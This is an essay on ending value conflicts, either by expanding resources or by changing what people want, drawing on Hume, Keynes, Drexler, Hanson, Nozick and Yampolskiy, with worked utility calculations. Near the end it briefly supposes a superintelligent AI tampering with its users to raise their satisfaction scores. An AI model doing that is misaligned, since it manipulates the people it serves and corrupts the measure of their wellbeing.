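# Resolving Value Conflict by Expanding Resources or by Changing What People Want

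## Five kinds of conflict and two ways to end them

A value conflict arises when two or more parties cannot all fully achieve their aims. The parties may be neighbours, faiths or states, and the aims may concern land, honour, God or the law. There are two ways to end such a conflict outright: to expand the available resources until every party has what it wants, or to change what at least one party wants. In most of politics, people instead tolerate one another or bargain, and they still want what they wanted before.

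### Two villages in a valley

Suppose that two communities, an upper village and a lower village, share a valley. They have five quarrels.

The conflict over water is the simplest. Both villages irrigate from one stream, which carries too little for both in a dry summer. This is a distributive conflict, in which the parties want more of something that people can divide and, with effort, increase. Neither village minds how much water the other has, as long as its own fields get enough.

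The villages also care which of them ranks higher, and each wants the grander festival and the taller tower. Rank is a positional good, a good whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. In a positional conflict, one side rises only if the other falls, so when both villages build taller towers, they use up stone and neither gains rank.

The villages also disagree about what people do at home. The lower village drinks behind closed doors, and the upper village thinks drinking is wicked. No drunkard ever wanders uphill, but the upper village still wants the drinking to stop. This makes the conflict external, a term borrowed from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The legal scholar Howard Chang explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that Dworkin distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference,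 for how goods and opportunities go to other people. Disapproval of other people's contraception or pornography is a standard example of an external preference. External preferences need not be hostile. Someone who is glad when anybody prospers, but gladder when members of his own race do, also has one.

Both villages claim a shrine on the ridge. For each of them it is a sacred value, a commitment that its holder refuses to trade for any material benefit. The upper village could offer a road, a granary or ten years of water, and the lower village would still refuse to give up its claim. Sacred conflicts over land are often harder still because the disputants regard the land as indivisible. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* notes the usual expectation that disputes over truly indivisible land will turn to military conflict sooner than others, but takes a more hopeful view, based on evolutionary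 and cognitive research on religion. The prospects for a settlement depend largely on whether the hill itself is indivisible or people only think of it that way, since only their thinking could change.

The last kind is jurisdictional conflict. One law binds both villages, and it must either close the market on the upper village's holy day or keep it open. The political philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls the condition behind this conflict the "circumstances of politics". *The Circumstances of Politics*, an article on Waldron's idea, defines the condition as one in which citizens feel the need for a common framework or decision but disagree about what it should be. If the villages felt no need for a common law, each could keep its own holy day and its own court.

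The want behind a dispute determines its class, and the object in dispute can be a misleading guide to that want. Dworkin's example, which Chang quotes, is a white applicant to a state law school that excludes black students. The applicant may favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, or because he has contempt for black people. Both motives lead to the same demand. If the school doubled its places, an applicant worried about his chances would have much less reason to make that demand, but one moved by contempt would have as much reason as before. The quarrel over the stream could be ambiguous in the same way, since the upper village may want the lower one to have to beg for water, and a new well would frustrate that want.

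Philosophers also disagree about whether external preferences deserve to be satisfied at all. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would ignore them, because counting them makes a person's prospects depend on how much other people respect his way of life. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that leaving them out looks like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang accepts Dworkin's distinction, but not all of his reasons. If Dworkin is right, the upper village's wish about the drinking is no reason to build anything or to change anyone's habits.

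### What each route does to the water dispute

Suppose the stream carries 100 units of water a day. The upper village wants 80 and the lower village wants 60, so the valley is 40 short.

The first route is abundance, which means having enough resources per person for everyone to meet ordinary material wants. The villages could dig a reservoir or pipe in water until the supply reaches 140. Less wasteful irrigation also counts, because it makes the same water go further without changing what anyone wants. A special form of this route is separation, which gives each party its own territory, jurisdiction or virtual world, run according to its own values.

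The second route is preference modification, which ends a conflict by changing what a party wants, by any means from argument to the design of new minds. Suppose 40 of the upper village's 80 units fill ornamental ponds. If the villagers stop caring about ponds, because a preacher persuades them or because their children grow up with other tastes, total demand drops to 100 and the stream is enough without any added water. The villagers have to actually lose interest, because if they still want the ponds and merely go without, the conflict is less visible but not over.

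Tolerance means going without. The lower village could accept 20 units, resent it, and still keep the peace for a century. Or the villages could bargain, splitting the stream 55 to 45 with a payment in grain. Bargains can greatly benefit both sides, especially in moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better according to each party's differing moral views. But neither tolerance nor bargaining changes what the parties want or the resources available.

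### Hume's two thought experiments and Rawls's reply

Both routes appear in *Of Justice*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume wanted to show that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He imagined changes to the human condition and asked whether the rules would still have a use.

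Hume first supposed that nature gave everyone, without any labour, whatever they could wish for. Nobody would bother to divide goods into mine and yours, because if someone took something of mine, I could just reach out and get something of equal value. Justice would be an "idle ceremonial". Hume thought that anyone could already see this with air and water, which people leave in common wherever they are plentiful. He added that in some countries people own water but not land, because water is scarce there and land is not.

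Next he supposed that resources stayed as scarce as they are but everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. Again the rules would be unnecessary, since nobody needs a boundary stone against a neighbour who shares all their joys and sorrows. Hume said that families come close to this. Religious enthusiasts had often tried to extend it by sharing their goods, until "the returning or disguised selfishness of men" drove them back to separate property. He wrote that producing extreme abundance or implanting "perfect moderation and humanity" in people would make justice useless. The golden age of the poets, he remarked, had both, with rivers of wine and milk and no avarice or ambition.

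The argument from abundance depends on the phrase about equal value, and it works for anything that has a substitute. A villager who loses a bucket of water in a wet year can fill another. But there is no second shrine of equal value and no spare first place in the ranking, so even on Hume's own terms, abundance resolves the distributive conflict but leaves at least two of the others unresolved.

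The argument from benevolence also has a gap, because complete goodwill removes the motive to grab but not the need to decide who gets what. In *On the Circumstances of Justice* (2016), the political theorist Adam Tebble repeats an example that Peter Vanderschraaf took from C. D. Broad. Some perfectly selfless people survive a shipwreck with a little food. Each is tempted to leave all of it to the others, and if they all do so, they starve. They need a rule for dividing the food just as selfish survivors would.

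In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) changed Hume's account more than he acknowledged when he said that he was adding nothing essential to it. Rawls listed two sorts of condition that make justice necessary. The objective ones include moderate scarcity, in which there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough to meet every demand. The subjective ones concern people's aims. Hume had relied on limited generosity, but Rawls relied instead on the fact that people have different plans of life and different religious, philosophical and political beliefs. Their aims need not be selfish. The ideals of saints and heroes, he wrote, "can be as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests", and he called conflicts over such ideals the most tragic of all.

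If that is right, wealth alone cannot make justice unnecessary. Tebble quotes a later essay in which Rawls accepted that people might overcome scarcity but still assumed that deep differences of doctrine would remain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen concluded that scarcity therefore does not help explain why justice is needed. Tebble agrees and gives an example of three faiths in a land where resources are unlimited. The first must build temple X and does not care about temple Y. The second must build Y and cannot allow X. The third forbids all temples, so more building materials would not resolve their conflict.

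This seems correct for people who have to live together, as in the jurisdictional conflict, but it is less clear for people who could live apart. A separate valley for each faith would satisfy all three, unless the third objects to temples anywhere. In that case its preference is external, and separation would not resolve the conflict.

Rawls's point is also a much stronger objection to relying on abundance than to relying on changed wants. He granted that disputes about justice would not occur in an association of saints who agreed on a common ideal, which is the extreme case of preference modification. Tebble doubts even this, arguing that rules would still be necessary under unanimity because no central authority could gather all the knowledge relevant to deciding what to do with the fruits of cooperation.

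The second route, changing what people want, ends a conflict when it makes the parties' values compatible, and making people more alike doesn't guarantee that. The two villages already agree that the shrine is holy, and that agreement is why they are in conflict. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls two sets of values resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both together. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might share a society that is both blissful and wise. Two worshippers of different deities have a lot in common on the surface, but they may gain less from a compromise with each other than either would from one with an environmentalist, because no single act of worship serves both gods.

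### How much is more worth?

Whether abundance can satisfy someone depends on how the value of extra resources changes as they pile up. There are three simple patterns.

A finite amount of resources can almost fully satisfy a bounded preference, such as thirst. With a logarithmic preference, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so value keeps growing but ever more slowly. With a linear preference, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. The table gives an example of each, scaled so that today's resources and their value both equal 1. The formulas are 2*x*/(1 + *x*), 1 + log₁₀ *x*, and *x*, respectively, where *x* is the amount of resources.

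| Resources | Bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 7 | 1,000,000 |

By the second row, the person with the bounded preference has nearly everything they want, while the person with the linear preference never gets any closer to having enough. A companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, shows how extreme this becomes when the linear preference is a moral view about the whole future. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible outcome. Whether a party's preference is bounded or linear also determines whether it could ever do better by fighting for everything than by sharing.

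A ceiling helps only if it is within reach. On the bounded formula, going from 0.01 units to 0.02 almost exactly doubles the value, just as on the linear one, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that moral views that place a limit on the value of the entire universe are linear in practice for this reason, since whatever humanity does is so small a part of the total. The table also covers only wants for an amount of something. The wish to outrank the other village depends on the gap between the two, and multiplying both sides' wealth by a million leaves them in the same order.

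Forethought accepts that selfish wants tend to be bounded and noble ones linear, since the value of spending on oneself usually falls off quickly, but it finds nothing incoherent in the exceptions. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want galaxies the way a collector wants coins. It is uncertain how common such preferences would be. Another Forethought essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, calls linear preferences "reasonably likely".

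Hume could treat both routes as thought experiments, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, could make them policies. Forethought expects that after AGI the people who decide society's direction will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today, which puts them in the bottom row of the table or below it. It also expects that, if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly. The collector of galaxies would then still be competing for resources long after a villager who wants enough water had stopped.

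Changing what people want would become possible at the same time. Forethought foresees people drastically altering their own natures and designing digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. *No Easy Eutopia* raises a related worry, that people could engineer their own and their offspring's preferences so that they are highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

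## The case for abundance

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a world depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted something close to Hume's world of plenty within a hundred years. He expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high by then. His forecast relied mostly on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and Keynes thought that technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He estimated that in the four thousand years before 1700, the best periods were at most twice as prosperous as the others.

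Keynes answered the objection that people always want more by dividing needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever our neighbours have, but we feel relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Relative needs may well be insatiable, because the standard rises with everyone's wealth. But people might soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough that they would rather spend their energy on something other than getting richer. Keynes concluded that the struggle for subsistence was not the permanent problem of the human race. For the two villages in the valley, water is an absolute need and the taller tower is a relative one, so his forecast is grounds for hope only about the water.

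Keynes also expected wealth to change what people admire. Once accumulating money no longer served much social purpose, people would see the love of it as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some would still chase wealth, but others would no longer have to applaud them. So even this classic case for abundance includes some change in what people want.

In Keynes's account, peace helps to produce abundance. He assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population", and he listed the determination to avoid wars among the things that would set the pace of progress. He did not argue that wealth would bring peace, so anyone who hopes to end conflicts through abundance needs a separate argument that it would.

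### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made such an argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same title. The name comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that almost everyone alive today would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler thinks that advanced AI could make such futures possible by automating production, and that the prospect of them could weaken the motives for conflict even before the wealth arrives.

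He starts from two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by 50%, from 1 to 1.5, both parties could move from 0.5 to 0.75. But if one takes 90% of the total, the other is left with 0.15, much less than before. So even 50% growth, which people usually regard as very large, still leaves the parties plenty to fight over.

If resources grow a thousandfold, from 1 unit to 1,000, a party whose share falls from 50% to 10% ends up with 100 units, which is 200 times what it started with. In the talk, Drexler described a world without poverty in which the ranking of rich and poor stays the same. In this example, which he said was serious, the billionaires build starships and the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft".

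Drexler also assumes that each party's utility, the value it gets from its resources, is logarithmic. In natural logarithms, an equal split of the 50% expansion adds 0.41 to each party's utility. A party that took 90% of the total instead would gain a further 0.59, more than it gains from the equal split. An equal split of the thousandfold expansion adds 6.9, and taking 90% would still add only 0.59 more, less than a tenth as much.

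Drexler also warns that "greed brings risk", because trying to take everything creates opponents who would otherwise have cooperated. Once a party allows for that, he argues, the expected gain from the attempt is negative, and its best policy is to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others. He thinks a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he adds that no competitor in an AI arms race can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. He expects this uncertainty to last, so no competitor can count on winning.

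### When would fighting pay?

A small calculation helps to separate the parts of this argument. The numbers are an illustration and are not Drexler's. Two parties hold half each of a stock *Q*. If they fight, the winner ends up with 90% and the loser with 10%. Let *p* be the chance that the party considering an attack would win. With logarithmic utility, attacking beats sharing when

*p* ln(0.9*Q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(0.1*Q*) > ln(0.5*Q*).

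The stock *Q* cancels out, leaving *p* > ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%. So if fighting only redistributes the stock, expanding it a thousandfold does nothing to deter a party with logarithmic utility.

If the loser also forfeits the expansion, it is left with the 0.5 it had at the start. Sharing gives 500 and winning gives 900, so fighting is the better choice only when *p* > ln 1,000 / ln 1,800, or about 92%. By the same calculation, even a party certain of victory should hold back if it sees more than an 8% chance that the war will ruin the expansion and leave it with 0.5. The size of the expansion now matters a lot. If the stock grew only tenfold, the threshold would be 80%.

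Bounded utility gives a different result. Let the value of holding *q* units be *q*/(*q* + 1), which never exceeds 1. Winning is then worth 0.14 more than sharing when the stock is 1, but only 0.0009 more when it is 1,000. Suppose that fighting lowers each side's utility by 0.001 whatever the outcome. When the stock is 1, this loss is trivial, about 0.3% of the value of each side's present holding. When the stock is 1,000, it is more than the gain from winning, so even a side certain to win would do better to share.

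With linear utility, fighting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 50%, both before and after the stock expands, but the prize grows from 0.4 to 400. A loss that deterred the attacker before the expansion could easily fail to do so afterwards.

| Utility | Threshold, stock of 1 | Threshold, stock of 1,000 | Threshold, stock of 1,000 and loser left with 0.5 | Prize for winning, stock of 1 | Prize for winning, stock of 1,000 |
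|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 73% | 73% | 92% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Bounded | 63% | 90% | 99.9% | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 56% | 0.4 | 400 |

The thresholds leave out any fixed loss from fighting, and the prize is the extra utility from winning rather than sharing. Utility has no common unit here, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The argument assumes that the parties' wants level off, so that a modest share is nearly as good as everything, and that fighting endangers the expansion itself. Logarithmic diminishing returns alone are not enough to replace these assumptions. The danger to the expansion is enough to restrain a party with logarithmic utility unless it is very confident of winning, but it hardly affects a party with linear utility, which would still fight with a 56% chance of winning. Some moral views about how to use the cosmos are linear,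 so the parties that are hardest to restrain may be acting on moral views rather than greed.

Drexler more or less concedes the point about logarithms in a footnote. He compares someone who could go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 with someone who could choose between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic function treats the two doublings as equal, but most people would care far more about the first. He takes this to show that a fixed utility function describes people badly across such a range, and that they judge a future windfall by their present circumstances. This seems right as psychology. It also means his conclusion rests on something closer to the bounded row of the table than to the logarithmic one.

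### One leap, and safety afterwards

Because people judge the windfall relative to what they already have, it matters how the wealth arrives. Drexler says that decision-makers must face, in effect, a single choice about a large expansion, and must understand the prospect in advance. The thousandfold expansion in the illustration is about ten doublings. If the parties see only one doubling ahead, and a loser forfeits that doubling but keeps what it already had, then with logarithmic utility fighting is worthwhile above a 54% chance of winning. The threshold is 92% when the parties see the whole expansion at once. If the wealth arrives in ten foreseeable instalments, they have ten occasions to fight, each with a fairly low threshold.

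Historical growth has been gradual. Drexler puts global growth at around 3.5% a year, which doubles output in about twenty years, and he accepts that an expansion by several orders of magnitude within one planning horizon would be new. This limits how far the past can support or undermine his argument. Whether richer societies have been less violent is a separate question, since none of them faced a choice like this one.

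The people who make the choice also have to find the leap believable. In 2018 Drexler thought they did not, because serious policy discussion had no room for assumptions like these. He suggested that analysts and diplomats prepare contingency plans and draft agreements without official endorsement, so that governments could turn to this work once reality gave business as usual "a hard shove". That seems sensible, but the timing is awkward because governments have to grasp how large the gains are before one of them is far enough ahead to think it can take them all for itself.

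The other condition is security, because the calculation assumed that sharing is safe, and it might not be. Suppose that a party that shares runs a one-in-five risk of a later attack that leaves it with 0.5, and that striking first would remove this risk. With logarithmic utility, the threshold then falls from 92% to 74%, almost exactly where it would be without the thousandfold expansion.

Drexler acknowledges this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his recent essays, where he writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He proposes that states use the same productive capacity that creates the wealth to build defensive systems quickly and in enormous numbers, and that they agree on ways to inspect one another. Inspections would reveal specific facts, such as whether a rival is preparing to strike, while protecting other secrets. He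 suggests that states could coordinate to deploy far more defence than offence and then check that they had done so, but he does not claim that technology naturally favours the defender. If the plan worked, one party could be much richer than another without threatening it.

This is the least developed part of the case, and Drexler himself says the topic needs further investigation. Coordinated deployment and mutual inspection are meant to provide security, but they already require a high degree of cooperation, which itself depends on security. Drexler answers that the parties can build confidence in small steps, starting from imperfect checks. That is possible, and a huge shared prize would give them a reason to try, but it wouldn't by itself create the confidence they need.

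He makes two further concessions. The first is that a vast increase in wealth can soften the competition for status somewhat, because unequal fortunes become compatible with a high standard of living for everyone, but it does not satisfy the wish to be ahead. The second is that power over other people "remains problematic". More optimistically, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper on governing AI far more capable than humans, suggest that power, too, has diminishing returns for most people. Most of us would rather be sure of power over one life, our own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. But a guarantee of peace must also cover the exceptions, who may be overrepresented among those who seek to rule.

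Drexler also acknowledges that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict. He believes it underlies much of the history of religious and ethnic hostility, but he thinks that hostility could now persist indefinitely even if the competition vanished. He says abundance cannot eliminate competition, but he hopes it can reduce the incentive to risk everything to win.

### What if there are more people to share with?

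Population growth could cancel a thousandfold gain in total resources. If the population doubled every thirty years, it would grow roughly a thousandfold in three centuries, leaving each person with about as much as before. Keynes saw this danger and put the power to control population first among the things that would govern the pace of progress.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson explained how the population could grow much faster. An upload is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Uploads would not need a childhood or an education, so a factory could produce trained adults as fast as it could build computers for them, if somebody paid.

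Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and considers letting someone make a copy of her. She might agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could start in debt and pay for its own hardware out of its wages. If a few lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until the wage for contract law drops to the lowest that any of them will accept. Most of the original lawyers would lose their jobs, and many of the remaining lawyers would be copies of the same person.

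Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. In a later version of his view, quoted on the economics website Econlib (2009), Hanson writes that incomes must eventually fall, either because people learn to make new people much faster or because economic growth slows below the rate at which population could grow. A reviewer of Hanson's ideas, also on Econlib, calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" as a description of biological humans, but accepts that it would become accurate once people could copy minds like software.

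Copying might also change what the population wants. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who accept low wages and whose values lead their line of copies to earn the most in the long run. In a footnote he suggests that these uploads would be roughly neutral about risk over the long term, with utility linear almost up to the total wealth of the world. If so, selection would push the population towards the row of the table in which abundance does least to discourage fighting. The remark is brief and tentative, and it concerns copying without limits, but it casts doubt on the assumption that Drexler's argument most depends on.

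Humans living alongside such minds might not be able to keep their share. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a universal basic income that includes digital minds, and argues that they could have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. Because digital minds could multiply so quickly, their claims would be "effectively insatiable". Equal payments to everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money went wherever it did the most good, nearly all of it would go to digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for another day might keep a digital mind alive for another year.

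Hanson replies that total wealth would still rise. Wages would collapse, but owners of land, shares and loans to uploads would get richer, so an ordinary person with a suitable mix of assets could stop working and still be better off. For people without such assets, he recommends taxing uploads and their copies rather than banning them. He also thinks that highly copied uploads would not regret their poverty, since they would have chosen many poorer copies over one rich original, much as parents accept the expense of children.

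Others would limit the creation of new minds. Bostrom and colleagues describe a rule under which anyone who creates a mind must first set aside enough money to guarantee it an adequate life. While the economy grows, society could also allow some new minds without an endowment, provided the population grows no faster than the economy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest similar bonds or quotas. To show that such rules need not discriminate against digital minds, they imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict that too, because otherwise a few enthusiasts would soon bankrupt the welfare system.

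An endowment rule would stop people from creating minds faster than they can fund them, but it would be politically difficult. Bostrom and colleagues note that preventing the outcome Hanson describes would require global coordination, because copying could continue wherever the rule did not apply. They also point out that if digital minds can vote, whoever makes the most copies can win elections. Societies would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of voters, or accept that the rich can buy political power by paying for copies.

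Many people would reject such limits on principle. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson criticises those who want strong limits on reproduction and says that strict control over the culture and loyalties of digital minds looks a lot like slavery. So lasting abundance seems to require a common law on reproduction, about which people have deep moral disagreements. The parties would have to deal with this jurisdictional conflict before they could rely on abundance to deal with others.

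### What if a few people own almost everything?

Even with a stable population, total wealth could grow a thousandfold while most people received little of it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think that such extreme concentration is likely. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) revisits Thomas Piketty's argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour complemented each other. When the rich accumulated more hammers, each hammer became less valuable and the labour needed to use it became more valuable.

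Full automation would remove that brake, because machines could supply the labor. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep increasing until the galaxies belong to the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors". Inequality could also grow between countries. Forethought's interview with Trammell, *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?*, raises the possibility that poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones.

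Bostrom and colleagues also raise political concerns. The first party to build superintelligent AI might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Automated security and surveillance could also let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or the wider elite.

This affects Drexler's argument as well as the distribution of wealth. The illustration gave each party half of the stock and left the outcome of a fight uncertain. A party with a 95% chance of winning is already above the 92% threshold, and a party that has lost its wages, its property and its ability to resist cannot deter an attack. Its share of the abundance would then depend on the owners' goodwill, unless it had secured that share earlier.

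The optimists' best reply is that very little goodwill would be enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every human $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, that would take about two centuries. In Hanson's scenario of an economy run by copied minds, the economy could double every year or even every month. At still higher levels of wealth, a single state might give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its income. Whether the state gave anything at all would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

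Shulman and Bostrom apply similar arithmetic to humans and digital minds. Suppose digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare, and thinks digital minds produce it most efficiently, would regard this as about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because 0.01% of such a large total would still make them extremely rich, and more wealth would add little. But this split would not satisfy someone who minded being poorer than the digital minds.

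Shulman and Bostrom admit that describing such a division is easier than making it last. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI or where, so most parties have a selfish reason to agree on insurance now. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a scheme that would redistribute some of the gains. Once a winner emerges, however, it no longer needs insurance and may be strong enough to ignore the agreement. Trammell and Patel favour a global progressive tax on capital, which they call "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme" (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). This tax, too, would require states to cooperate while they still had the power to enforce it.

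Minimal generosity also has a limit that no amount of money can remove. Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to values that have a little support, face no direct opposition, and go unmet only because they cost too much. A very rich patron who cared slightly about the two villages could build them a reservoir without noticing the expense. He could not so easily grant the upper village's wish that the lower village stop drinking, because the lower village would oppose it.

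## The case for separate worlds

The rich patron could, however, buy the lower village a valley of its own, so that each village could keep its own rule about the holy day. This is separation, which uses abundance to provide more space. Writers have proposed it on scales from the commune to the galaxy.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment in which you can create any world, with any inhabitants, by imagining it, and then live there. Everyone else there has the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and move to it, and the people in that world can leave it too. People go on leaving and creating worlds until, perhaps, some worlds are stable, meaning nobody in them can imagine a lasting world they would prefer. Nozick called a world that everyone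 is free to leave an association, and a world that confines some of its people an "east-berlin".

Because members are free to leave, nobody can rule a stable association as an absolute monarch and exploit the rest, who would do better in the same world without him. Nozick also argued that associations would compete for members as firms compete for workers. Suppose a newcomer's presence is worth 10 to the members of any of several associations. If one offers her 6, another gains by offering 7, and the bidding continues until she gets about 10. Each person then receives what they contribute, unless everyone in a world accepts some other principle, such as equal shares.

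The model needs a restriction because a world's creator could imagine people who want above all to live in his world as slaves. They would never leave, so the freedom to leave would not protect them. Nozick therefore ruled out inhabitants whose attachment to the world, or to its ruler, follows from the way the creator describes them. He also ruled out cases where the creator merely knows, for instance from a theory of conditioning, that a certain upbringing would cause the attachment. So this argument for separate worlds works only if nobody designs the inhabitants' wants to fit their world.

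Nozick's real-world counterpart to the model is what he calls the framework, a wide range of communities that people can reshape, leave, and join if the members admit them. His main argument for it is that people differ too much for one community to suit them all. He gives a long list of people that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Frank Sinatra and the Buddha, and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for every one of them. Communities inside the framework can be illiberal. They can restrict books and sexual behaviour, or refuse to let any member opt out of equal sharing. Nozick would not let a state impose such rules, but he thought that people could freely agree to them.

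Nozick acknowledged how far reality falls short of the model. We cannot create ideal companions at will. Real communities interfere with one another, so they need defences and some way to settle disputes. Moving is hard, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick also granted that "don't join" is a stronger reply to a dissatisfied person than "leave", since someone who has lived in a place for most of their life has friends and roots there. He suggested that new members could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community later departs from an agreed structure, and could use the money to leave. This protects adults who join, but not people born in the community, who never had a chance to negotiate.

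### A government for the islands

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) works out what sort of government such an arrangement might need. He starts from a problem with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule permits a cigarette billboard that leads more people to smoke. If harm includes anything that weakens society, every group has grounds to ban what other groups do, and arguments about which practices are harmful never end. He thinks religious toleration worked because Catholics and Protestants no longer had to settle which of them was right, and he wants a similar way out of arguments about culture.

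In his story a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Some colonists ban sexual deviance and unwholesome films. Others ban slurs, and a group of dieters forbids leaving an open box of doughnuts at work. A united government, UniGov, has a few duties across all the islands. It uses a common army to stop invasions, stops pollution that threatens other islands, and forbids any island to broadcast material to another that does not want it. It also guarantees that anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. UniGov "burns their city and salts their field" if a community tries to stop them.

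Alexander hopes that the freedom to leave would also improve conditions on each island. A factory owner whose workers can move to a cooperative for free has a reason to treat them better. Parents could abuse this freedom by sending their children to one island's expensive schools and then moving away to avoid its taxes, so UniGov would charge such people extra.

UniGov does less than most governments, but it still has to decide how much pollution is too much, which broadcasts count as unwanted, and when family pressure on someone to stay becomes coercion. These jurisdictional conflicts would be fewer than in a single society, which is a real gain, but the islands would still need one answer to each. Alexander avoids this problem by imagining that Christians, capitalists and everyone else are intensely patriotic about the Archipelago. People who disagree about nearly everything would have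 to share a strong commitment to leaving one another alone, and some of them would first have to change what they want.

Alexander also had doubts about exit in his Slate Star Codex post. Americans can move between fifty states with quite different taxes, schools and gun laws, and many could move to Canada, but few do so for political reasons because jobs, property, friends and family keep them where they are. There is also no empty archipelago to settle. He concluded that the scheme was impractical, though he thought societies could move some way towards it through subcultures and online communities with their own rules. Very cheap production might supply the missing land, but it would do less to overcome the reluctance to move, since people would still leave friends behind even if moving were free. His islanders also choose to live apart, unlike many of the people separated by real partitions.

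### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) takes the idea to its limit, a community of one. He is concerned with value alignment, the problem of getting highly capable AI to act on the values of its users, who will probably include all of humanity. He divides the problem into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He considers the second task the hardest and perhaps impossible, because moral philosophy and the mathematics of voting both suggest that any way of combining values sacrifices somebody's interests.

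Yampolskiy proposes to avoid having to reconcile different people's values. Superintelligent AI would give each person a simulated universe that they couldn't distinguish from the physical world, and would keep adjusting it to that person's values alone. People might live there as software copies of themselves, or keep their ordinary bodies and have robots care for them. They could undo actions they regretted, and could be kings, slaves or villains. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if they forgot they were in a simulation.

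Separate worlds remove the task of merging people's values, but not the tasks of reading those values accurately and representing them in a computer. Yampolskiy assumes that both can be done, though his own example shows how large an assumption this is. The now-defunct Open-Source Wish Project tried to word common wishes so precisely that nobody could misinterpret them. Its wish for immortality specified how much faster than average the body must heal, and provided a phrase that the wisher could say five times to become younger. Yampolskiy thinks that even this wording could easily go wrong.

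He also assumes that the AI is already well aligned, so that it will not tamper with its users to raise their satisfaction scores. The simulations also depend on computers in the physical world, which Yampolskiy calls "base reality". He admits that people with extreme preferences might sabotage it to stop others from living as they please. He expects it to be easier to defend once most people have moved into simulations, but he leaves the means of defending it to future work. He says that if an AI fails, the damage will stay within its own simulated universe. That may be true of an AI that runs one universe, but every user depends on base reality, so the damage would not be contained if the AI that looks after it failed.

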